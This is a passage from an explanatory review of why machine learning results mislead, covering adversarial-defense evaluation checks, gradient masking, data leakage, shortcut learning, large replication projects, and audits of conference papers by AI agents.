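Each warning comes with a suggested remedy, such as more steps or averaging over noise. Tests of the program covered seven defenses, with 100 images for each. The table shows each defense's accuracy under the original attack, under Auto-PGD (the automatically tuned attack in AutoAttack) with each of its two losses, and under the attack revised in response to the warnings.

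| Defense | Original attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Scrambled gradient | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise-and-distance detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
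| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Switching between two standard losses changed accuracy by 99 points on the first defense and by 65 points in the opposite direction on the fifth. The lead developer of the last defense also co-wrote the indicators paper.

The program raised no warnings on an undefended model or on an adversarially trained one that kept 48 percent accuracy. On the defense with the scrambled gradient, two warnings remained after the fixes, when accuracy was 9 percent. These correctly indicated that a stronger attack was possible, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced a model with this defense to zero.

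Pintor and colleagues chose defenses whose evaluations others had mostly already discredited, so their results show that the indicators can catch known mistakes. It is less clear how often the indicators raise false alarms. The team also ran Auto-PGD on six recent models, most of them from RobustBench. The last of the six warnings appeared for every model, and the team called all six evaluations unreliable. That warning is based on ten images, and one failure among the ten is enough to trigger it. The team did not show that a better attack lowers these models' accuracy, and several of the models use forms of adversarial training, the method that has held up best.

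A lack of warnings from the program does not prove robustness either, as Pintor and colleagues say. They compare the program to software testing, which removes some known bugs but cannot show that none remain. Fixing the problems behind the last two warnings usually requires designing a new loss, which is the hard part of an adaptive attack.

### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defense evaluation to a mathematical proof. Mathematicians reject a proof if they find a flaw in one step, without having to show that the theorem is false, but critics of a defense normally have to break it. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted a way to show that an evaluation is flawed without first finding a better attack.

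Their method builds a slightly altered version of the defense that certainly has a weakness, then checks whether the original attack finds it. For each test image *x* and size limit ε, it works as follows:

1. Draw random images well inside the limit around *x*, and others exactly at distance ε.
2. Pass all of them through every layer of the defended network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "0" for *x* and the inner images and "1" for those at the edge. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate the two groups perfectly.
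4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from *x*.

Every edge image differs from the original by an allowed amount, and the classifier gives it a different answer, so an adversarial example must exist. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 0.95.

They applied this to the evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. The test gave new information about the other two, which had never been broken. For the first, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4 percent of the time. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. With this fixed, and with 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 on the test and cut the defense's accuracy from 60 to at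 most 1 percent. The second was a detector that the original attack was not designed to evade, and a new attack reduced its accuracy from 99 to below 12 percent.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One aimed a sound attack away from the model's own answer instead of the correct one, so the attack sometimes corrected a mistake the model had already made. The test cannot detect this error because the altered model always classifies the starting image correctly. For the other defense, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and purely random search found it more than 75 percent of the time.

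Failing the test is not a perfect guide either. Four of the improved attacks broke their defenses but still scored below 0.95, which suggests that even better attacks exist. Because all thirteen original evaluations were flawed, the study could not measure how often the test would reject a sound one.

The person who runs the test also sets its difficulty, for instance by choosing how many inner and edge images to draw. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing its success rate with that of random search. An attack that does much better than random search has passed, and may be strong enough to properly estimate the defense's robustness. If the two rates are close, passing is weak evidence that the attack is strong.

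The basic version of the test works only for networks whose last layer is linear. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to detectors and two other designs, and they advise researchers who propose more unusual defenses to build their own version. Those researchers would then choose both the test and the attack, so they would need to publish the random-search result for readers to judge either one.

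## Gradient masking, data leakage and shortcut learning: errors that look like progress

A higher score usually means a better model, but it can also come from a flawed test. When a defense's score is misleading, the cause is often gradient masking, which keeps the attack from using the model's gradient. Elsewhere in machine learning, test answers may leak into training, or a model may learn a shortcut, relying on a cue that goes with the right answer only in the data at hand.

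### How rounding can hide a wrong answer

An attack such as PGD follows a gradient, which a program computes by working backward through the model and multiplying the slopes of all its layers. If one layer has a slope of zero, the whole product is zero. Gradient masking means that the gradient no longer leads the attack to adversarial examples, although they still exist.

An invented model with a single number as its input shows how this works. The model rounds the input *x* to the nearest tenth and subtracts 0.55:

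$$s(x)=\operatorname{round}_{0.1}(x)-0.55.$$

A model answers "cat" if its score is negative and "dog" if it is positive. The input is 0.52, the right answer is "cat", and the attacker may raise or lower the input by up to 0.05. The model rounds 0.52 to one decimal place, gets a score of −0.05 from 0.5, and correctly answers "cat". It would answer "dog" for any input from 0.55 up, which is 0.03 away and within the attacker's limit. But a slightly different input, such as 0.521, also rounds to 0.5, so the slope at 0.52 is zero and a gradient attack never moves, even if larger changes are allowed.

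Without the rounding, the score would be *x* − 0.55, which changes sign at the same point, so the rounding does not make the model more robust. An attacker who tried random inputs within the limit would succeed one time in five.

To get past the rounding, the attacker runs the real model forward but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had a slope of 1. Following that gradient increases the input. With steps of 0.02, the input reaches 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5, and then 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and makes the model output "dog".

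Athalye and colleagues call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It works for any cleaning step *g* whose output resembles its input. For a classifier *f* and the current image $\hat x$, they use

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and uses it to change the uncleaned one. Other steps need a different stand-in. In thermometer encoding, for example, each entry in the row of ones and zeros jumps from 0 to 1 when the color value passes a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jump with a ramp that rises gradually from the threshold.

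They used the stand-in only on the backward pass. When they also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "shattered" if it does not exist or is wrong, as in the rounding example. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient.

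In a randomized defense, the gradient changes from one run to the next. Suppose the slope at some point is +6 in half the runs and −4 in the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should increase the input, but an attack that runs the model once per step goes the wrong way half the time. Averaging 100 runs gives the right direction about 97 percent of the time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur in defenses that run a network many times, using each output as the next input. The product of 100 slopes of 0.9 is about 0.00003, and the product of 100 slopes of 1.1 is about 14,000, neither of which is much use to an attacker. One solution is to replace the entire loop with a stand-in when computing the gradient. Against defenses such as Defense-GAN, the attacker can instead search only among images that the generator can produce, by adjusting the generator's input. An ideal version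 of the defense would leave those images unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need a gradient through the loop.

In all these cases the design of the defense causes the masking, and Athalye and colleagues call the result "obfuscated gradients". During training, a model can also learn to have gradients that point the wrong way, even when no step in its code obviously breaks them.

Gradient masking can happen without a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks on the three convolutional networks, a common type of image model, sometimes failed even with no limit on the changes to the image. The models were accurate, but numerical instability made the computed gradients zero. Mahmood and colleagues solved this with Croce and Hein's scale-free loss,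 which they had to modify because it divides by a gap involving the third-highest class score, and a ballot bubble has only two classes. They knew of no earlier case of masking that did not come from a defense.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Three are also in the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues: random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful, and an attack with no limit on the changes sometimes fails. The other two are that an attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with access, and that a one-step attack does better than one that takes many steps, probably because the longer search got stuck.

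The rounding model shows every sign of gradient masking except a one-step attack outperforming an iterative one. For example, an attacker who can see only the scores could compare the scores for inputs of 0.47 and 0.57 and learn which way to change the input.

Sometimes the original paper already contains such a sign. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80 percent accuracy for the adversarially trained version of the defense, but only 67 percent on adversarial examples made on a different model.

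The 2025 paper *Keep It Real* adds another check, for defenses that compress images to remove an attacker's changes. It replaces the gradient of one such defense with random noise and finds that the defense does about as well as before. The real gradient is therefore no more useful to the attack than noise, which suggests that masking explains the apparent robustness.

Defense developers still run the 2018 checks for masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports three of them for a new network component and concludes that the component does not rely on masking. These checks are useful, but Athalye and colleagues warn that their signs of masking may not catch every case. A defense can also fail without any masking, as the defense with a detector for each class did in 2020.

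### Eight kinds of leakage

Researchers test a model on data that it did not see in training because they want to know how well it will do on new cases. Data leakage means that information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model and inflates its score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types:

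1. The researchers have no separate test set and score the model on its training data.
2. They prepare the training and test data together, for instance by filling in missing values before splitting the data.
3. They use all the data, including the test set, to choose which variables the model should use.
4. The same records appear in both sets.
5. The model uses a variable that it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
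6. The model predicts the future, but its training data include records from after the test period.
7. The training and test cases are related. A study of tissue images put pictures of the same patients in both sets, although its claim was about new patients.
8. The test cases don't represent the population in the claim. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

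They collected reviews in which researchers had looked for such errors in their own fields. The 2023 article reports 294 affected papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in medicine found them in 3 of 15.

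These counts do not give a rate. Kapoor and Narayanan call theirs a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. But people are more likely to write such reviews where they already suspect a problem. The count also depends on the criteria for including a paper. The 2022 preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review, while the later list counts 16 of them. For a narrower group, *scicode-lint* (2026), a paper on software that looks for such errors, cites a 2025 finding that 45 percent of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis used procedures consistent with leakage.

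Leakage can go unnoticed in prominent work. Kapoor and Narayanan's AI Snake Oil post *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak.

### How much a leak matters

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced leaks into tests on 2,047 public datasets and measured how much the scores rose. The score was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

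Rescaling the training and test data together, a textbook example of leakage, changed the AUC by 0.005 at most. Picking the best of several models by their test scores raised it by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. The gain from picking seeds disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. All the datasets were tables with two possible outcomes, so these effects may differ in size for images or text.

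### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined civil war prediction, where complex models seemed far better than an older statistical method, logistic regression. Political scientists try to predict these wars from facts about a country, such as its income and form of government. Logistic regression estimates the risk from a weighted sum of these factors. Newer papers used methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

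They searched the literature and found 12 relevant papers with complete code and data. Four of them contained leaks, and only those four claimed that complex models did better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading political science journals.

The best-known case is a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give these AUCs for its random forest and for the three logistic regressions it competed with:

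| Model | Published | Original method run again | After correcting the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Random forest, Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The test set was missing more than 95 percent of its values, including every value for 70 of the 90 variables. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps with a program that used the training and test data together, including the column that recorded whether a war had started. The program therefore filled in different values for war and peace. For example, values for farm exports as a share of the economy overlapped heavily between war and peace in the original training data, but the filled-in values did not overlap.

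This helped the random forest more than its rivals, because a forest can learn that peace goes with a narrow range of values, while logistic regression can learn only that the risk rises or falls as a variable increases. Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the effect with artificial data. As they deleted more of one variable's values and filled the gaps in the same way, the forest's test accuracy rose.

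Filling in missing values is the same type of leak as the rescaling that Roth found harmless. But in most of Roth's tests, only summary figures such as averages leaked, while here the filled-in values contained the answers. Knowing the type of leak is therefore not enough to judge how much damage it did.

Two other papers reused the filled-in training data, so their results seemed to be independent confirmation of the finding. In one, the complex model's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 after correction, below logistic regression's 0.79. In the other, the complex models' lead over logistic regression fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

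The fourth paper gave its models variables that revealed the answer, such as the number of civil wars in progress. Its best model was right 99.0 percent of the time, against 86.1 percent for always predicting peace. That baseline was also weak. The rule that a country at war last year is at war this year is right 97.5 percent of the time, and no model beat it once the leaks were removed.

The corrected figures show only that the complex models' advantage was unsupported. They are not good estimates of how predictable civil wars are. The 2016 paper's test set had only 19 outbreaks of war, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.64 means little, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not endorse testing on data with 95 percent of the values missing.

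Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. After two published critiques of the 2016 paper, its authors revised their code, but the new version still had the leak. Rerunning the original method gave 0.95, slightly better than the published result, so a code audit that checked only whether the numbers could be reproduced would have missed the leak.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also score well by learning the wrong thing, even when its training and test data are properly separated. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use.

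"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes.

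At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three would score equally well on a test set drawn in the same way, however large it is. The same problem occurs with photographs. If most pictures of cows show grass, a model can do well by detecting grass, but it may then fail on a cow on a beach.

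Psychologists who study animals have long known about this problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell apart subtly different colors on the walls of a maze, despite their poor color vision, because they could smell the paint.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from Indiana University for an outside test. A model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those sources and 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

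Much of the 0.931 AUC came from recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2 percent at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied over 90 percent of the pneumonia cases but only a fifth of the other X-rays. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient got an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of X-rays from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

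Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, that differed only in those rates.

| Share with pneumonia in training | AUC on the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

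As the hospital became a better clue to the diagnosis, the internal score rose and the outside score fell. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the gap between the two columns in the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

The combined model's score of 0.931 exaggerated what it could do. It scored only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. But training on both sources did not clearly harm the model. Although its score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, models trained on one source alone did no better there, scoring 0.725 and 0.756.

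### Where the categories overlap

Geirhos and colleagues cite the pneumonia study as an example of shortcut learning, while Kapoor and Narayanan cite it as leakage of the eighth type. Both descriptions are reasonable. For Kapoor and Narayanan, the problem depends on what the paper claims. If it claims only that its model works on a mixture of patients from these two sources, 0.931 is a fair score, but if it claims that the model detects pneumonia in X-rays generally, the test set is wrong for the claim. Geirhos and colleagues describe what the model learned, which is the same whatever the paper claims.

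The table compares typical cases of each error.

| | Gradient masking | Data leakage | Shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score was meant to measure | Accuracy under the worst allowed change | Accuracy on new cases | Accuracy at the intended task, wherever people use the model |
| What it measured | Accuracy under attacks that had lost their way | Accuracy on cases about which the model had improper information | Accuracy where the cue and the answer go together |
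| Who introduced the flaw | Usually the designer of the defense, often unintentionally | The researcher who prepared the data or chose the variables | Whoever collected the data left the cue, and training picked it up |
| Does fresh test data expose it? | No | Usually, unless researchers prepare the new data in the same way | Only if the data come from a different source |
| Does inspecting the code expose it? | Often, if the design causes it | Often, if the data are available too | Rarely, since the code may have no errors |
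| Does it take an attacker? | Usually | No | No, but someone has to suspect the cue |

Testing a defense on new images cannot make up for a weak attack, and fresh data do not always reveal leakage either. Muchlinski and colleagues tested on a separate set of later years, but the program that filled in missing values had also used the outcomes for those years.

Software can find some leaks. Roth cites a 2025 tool that tracks training and test data through a program, and 93 percent of its detections are correct. Finding other leaks requires subject knowledge that a program lacks, such as the fact that a patient's blood pressure drugs reveal the diagnosis.

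The hard part of finding a shortcut is thinking of the cue. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on inpatient wards than in the emergency department, and a network could tell X-rays from the two apart with 100 percent accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out how only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one set of images with the colors inverted.

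### Testing the analogy

Roughly, data leakage contaminates the data, gradient masking disables the attack used to measure robustness, and shortcut learning relies on a real pattern that does not hold in other settings. These distinctions help in choosing a remedy, which is to clean the data, use a different attack, or test in another setting, respectively. Each distinction has exceptions.

Even when the data are clean, information about the test set can leak through a researcher's choices, as when someone tries ten random seeds and reports the one that did best on the test set. Jessica Hullman, in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, observes that leakage can seem less dependent on human decisions than the flexible analyses that preregistration is meant to prevent. That description fits a faulty program for filling in missing data better than it fits picking a seed. Picking a seed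 is also the form of leakage most like adjusting a defense until a fixed set of attacks fails. But in Roth's experiments, more test data removed the advantage of picking a seed, whereas testing a defense on more images does not make the attacks stronger.

Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues note that X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the chest tube inserted to treat it. A model that looked for tubes might do well at any hospital, because doctors everywhere treat the condition this way. It would still be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet. A test set from another hospital would not reveal this unless it included untreated patients.

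The description fits masking best when a designer adds a step such as rounding that stops the attack but leaves the model as vulnerable as before. It fits less well when the masking comes from training. A model in adversarial training can reduce its loss either by becoming robust or by making the training attack fail, and nothing in the training objective favors the first. If it does the second, it has learned what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut, a rule that does well under the test it was trained for and badly under a different one. The adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding followed this pattern.

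## Large replication projects in psychology, biology and machine learning

Researchers found most of the errors described so far because they suspected a particular paper or method. Such cases show how papers fail, but to learn how often they fail, researchers have to choose studies by a rule, before they know which are weak, and repeat as many as they can. Psychologists published the best-known project of this kind in 2015. Cancer biologists and social scientists followed, and in 2026 AI agents began checking hundreds of machine learning papers.

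### One hundred psychology studies

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Teams first chose from the 20 earliest articles in each journal, and the coordinators added ten more at a time when the remaining articles became hard to match with a team. By default, a team repeated the last experiment in an article, because the first is often only a preliminary demonstration. The team asked the original authors for their materials and for comments on its plan, registered the plan publicly, and ran the study. A separate analyst recalculated every result.

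Of the 100 original results, 97 were positive. The replications had, on average, a 92 percent chance of detecting an effect of the published size, so about 89 of those 97 should have succeeded if every effect had been real and accurately measured. Only 35 (36 percent) were statistically significant in the original direction. The rate was lower in social psychology (14 of 55) than in cognitive psychology (21 of 42). The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications.

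The collaboration also measured success in three other ways. In 47 percent of cases, the original effect size fell within the replication's 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes compatible with the new data. When the collaboration pooled each original study with its replication, 68 percent of the combined results were significant. The teams judged that 39 percent of the effects had replicated.

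These definitions can give different results for the same study. In an invented example close to the project's averages, an original study of 57 people finds a correlation of 0.40. Two teams repeat it, one with 71 people and the other with 400, and both find a correlation of 0.20.

| Test of success | Replication with 71 people | Replication with 400 people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new result significant? | No (p = 0.09) | Yes |
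| Is 0.40 inside the new 95% interval? | Yes (−0.03 to 0.41) | No (0.10 to 0.29) |
| Is the pooled result significant? | Yes | Yes |

Both teams measured the same effect, but the small replication fails some tests that the large one passes and passes others that the large one fails. Pooling the original and replication data is the most lenient test because it counts the original data again. If the original result was published partly because it was large, the pooled estimate is too favorable.

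### The dispute over what the result meant

Six months later, *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016) argued that the collaboration had made three statistical errors and that its data were consistent with quite high reproducibility.

Gilbert and colleagues complained that some replications differed a good deal from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. They also objected that the collaboration had repeated each study only once. An earlier project, Many Labs, had repeated each of its studies in about 35 laboratories and pooled the results, which gave a success rate of 85 percent. Gilbert and colleagues calculated that this rate would have been only 34 percent if Many Labs had repeated each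 study once. They also found that replications whose plan the original authors had endorsed succeeded 59.7 percent of the time, compared with 15.4 percent for the rest, and concluded that departures from the original methods had biased the replications toward failure.

The gap in endorsements is large, but it has other explanations. The group without endorsements included studies whose original authors had not replied. Authors who privately doubted a finding may also have been slower to endorse a replication. The collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than either team's experience did, though this too is only a correlation.

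The calculation about Many Labs uses the confidence-interval test, the hardest of the collaboration's measures to interpret. Even if every replication were perfect, the original effect would fall inside the replication's confidence interval less than 95 percent of the time, because the original estimate also contains chance error. For the 73 pairs of studies where it could calculate an expected rate, the collaboration expected 78.5 percent of the original effects to fall inside the interval and found that 41.1 percent did.

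Members of the collaboration replied in the same issue of *Science*. Their *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (2016) attributes the optimistic reading to statistical misconceptions and to causal conclusions drawn from selected correlations. It concedes that the data allow both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and that "neither are yet warranted". In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert, King and colleagues wrote that they were delighted that the other side now saw no grounds for pessimism, but they did not dwell on its statement that optimism was not yet warranted either.

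Both sides accepted the measurements, in which 35 of 97 replications were significant. They disagreed about how many significant results to expect, which depends on how closely each replication matched its original and how large the true effects were. One replication per study was not enough to determine either.

### Larger samples and other fields

In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments that had appeared in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015, using samples about five times as large as the originals on average. Thirteen of the 21 replications (62 percent) showed a significant effect in the same direction as the original. By other measures, the replication rate was between 57 and 67 percent. The average effect was about half the published size. With samples that large, chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the eight failures.

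Two drug companies had reported that they could confirm only 11 and 25 percent of the landmark cancer biology findings they tested. They gave almost no information about which studies they had repeated or how, so outsiders could not tell what had gone wrong. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on a public replication project in which reviewers had to approve each experimental plan before work began.

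The project planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and completed 50, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) describe the obstacles in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. Many papers left out basic statistics, and the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. Some original teams did not share materials, and some experiments did not behave as the published methods suggested.

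The 50 experiments produced 158 effects that the team could compare with the originals. For positive effects, the typical replication effect was 85 percent smaller than the original. The team counted a replication as successful if it passed at least three of five tests. By that rule, 40 percent of positive results replicated, as did 80 percent of the results in which the original researchers had found no effect, although there were only 15 of those.

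The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the newest large project, SCORE, which 865 researchers carried out. Its coordinators randomly selected papers published between 2009 and 2018 in dozens of social and behavioral science journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes replications of 274 claims from 164 of these papers. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not used. Most of the replications were almost certain to detect an effect of the published size.

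By the usual standard, 49 percent of the papers replicated. For another 10 percent, the replication found a significant result that contradicted the original pattern, and for the rest it found no significant effect. Replication rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5 to 63.1 percent, but the samples were small and the differences could easily be due to chance.

The table compares three of the projects. The cancer column covers positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, and the SCORE column counts papers.

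| Definition of success | Psychology, 2015 | Cancer biology, 2021 | SCORE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the original direction | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% interval | 47% | 18% | 29% |
| Original and replication significant when pooled | 68% | 62% | 75% |

Depending on the measure, either 18 or 62 percent of the cancer findings held up. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication to their own data and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. They also asked the researchers who had run the replications for an overall judgment, but the answers followed statistical significance almost perfectly and so did not provide an independent standard. By contrast, a paper that claims a certain robust accuracy for a defense has already specified the measure an attacker must lower.

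The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE also repeated published analyses on the original data. Data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. Researchers tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately in 74 percent of cases and precisely in 54 percent. When data and code were both shared, those figures were 91 and 77 percent. When the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, such as census records, the figures were 38 and 11 percent.

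For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper received the data and the question, and each chose their own method. About 74 percent of the analyses reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. The analysts varied the procedure and kept the data, as an attacker does, but the project did not treat one dissenting analysis as a refutation. If dissent were random, all five analysts would agree with the original for 0.74⁵, or 22 percent, of papers, so about 78 percent would have failed under that rule. Dissent probably clusters in weaker papers, so the real figure would be lower.

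### Re-implementing machine learning papers by hand

In 2019 Edward Raff reported his attempt to re-implement 255 machine learning papers from 1984 to 2017 without using their authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75 percent of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5 percent) met that standard.

Raff's sample is larger than any of the psychology projects', but he had collected the papers over several years through his own research interests. The papers he wanted to use may be more practical or clearer than average, so the 63.5 percent describes papers chosen by one experienced researcher. It also reflects his own mistakes and the limits of his patience, because he counted a paper as a failure when he could not get it to work.

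*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* covered 30 highly cited AI studies. Eight needed data or hardware that the team could not realistically get. Of the other 22, six reproduced fully and five partly. Among studies that shared both code and data, 86 percent reproduced at least partly. SCORE found the same pattern, and the reason is uncertain in both cases. Shared code makes a study easier to re-run, but careful researchers may also be more likely to share their code.

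### Agents that check whole conferences

Human teams seldom have time to check more than a few dozen papers a year. In July 2026 SAI, a company whose co-founder Chenhao Tan teaches at the University of Chicago, published an audit in which AI agents checked all 168 oral papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Organizers choose oral papers as the best of the accepted work, and these were the top 0.7 percent of 23,918 submissions. The agents downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments, and compared the results with the papers' claims.

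Only 104 of the papers had public code. According to the Chinese news article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), SAI completed 105 full reproductions. More than 40 percent of the claims reproduced in 34 of them, and more than 80 percent in eight. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports the same 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. This makes little difference to the share above 80 percent, which is 7.6 percent of 105 or 8.7 percent of 92. It matters more that 程 describes the remaining 58 papers as impossible to reproduce, because a paper with a third of its claims confirmed would also fall below the 40 percent threshold.

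Fully re-running a typical paper in the audit would cost about $8,900 at Google Cloud's list prices, 机器之心 reports. The estimate exceeded $100,000 for 17 papers and was nearly $2.2 million for one.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held a public contest from July 15 to August 2, 2026, in which anyone could use a coding agent to try to reproduce an ICML paper and publish a log of what it found (*ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, 2026). An automated judge checked the logs, and organizers reviewed the winners by hand. The contest offered prizes for the best reproductions and one for the best negative result.

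Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. The judge verified at least one claim in 51 percent of the papers, and 266 papers, or 12 percent, reproduced completely. In 23 percent of papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. The 51 and 23 percent figures both set a low bar, since each requires only one such claim per paper and papers averaged about 16 claims.

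Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11 percent of those examined. The rate must be higher among papers with more than one log, since only those could produce a conflict. Agents working from the same paper, sometimes with the same code, disagreed about whether its claims held. Human reviewers found that some alleged falsifications were wrong.

Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took a cheaper approach in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system, AuditOwl, uses a language model to read a paper's code and look for the evidence behind each claim. They drew 100 papers at random from the empirical work at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference, and the system could retrieve code for 87 of them. After a second pass in which a model tried to refute each finding, AuditOwl listed 609 discrepancies,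 a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity.

Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and 10 percent either incorrect or trivial. The listed findings are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the check did not measure how many problems AuditOwl missed. A discrepancy in the code also does not mean that the published number is wrong, because AuditOwl did not repeat the full experiments.

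### What a failed re-run can mean

The headline figures from these audits mix several kinds of failure, and most of them have no bearing on whether a claim is true.

Missing code is the most common obstacle. SAI found no code for 64 of the 168 oral papers. In Iversen and colleagues' sample, 13 of 100 papers released no code, and there were only eight for which AuditOwl could locate the code behind every result it traced. SAI also found a paper that reported a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its released code included neither the judge nor a script to produce the table. The table may be accurate, but readers can't check it. Auditors can't find this kind of gap in a paper that released no code.

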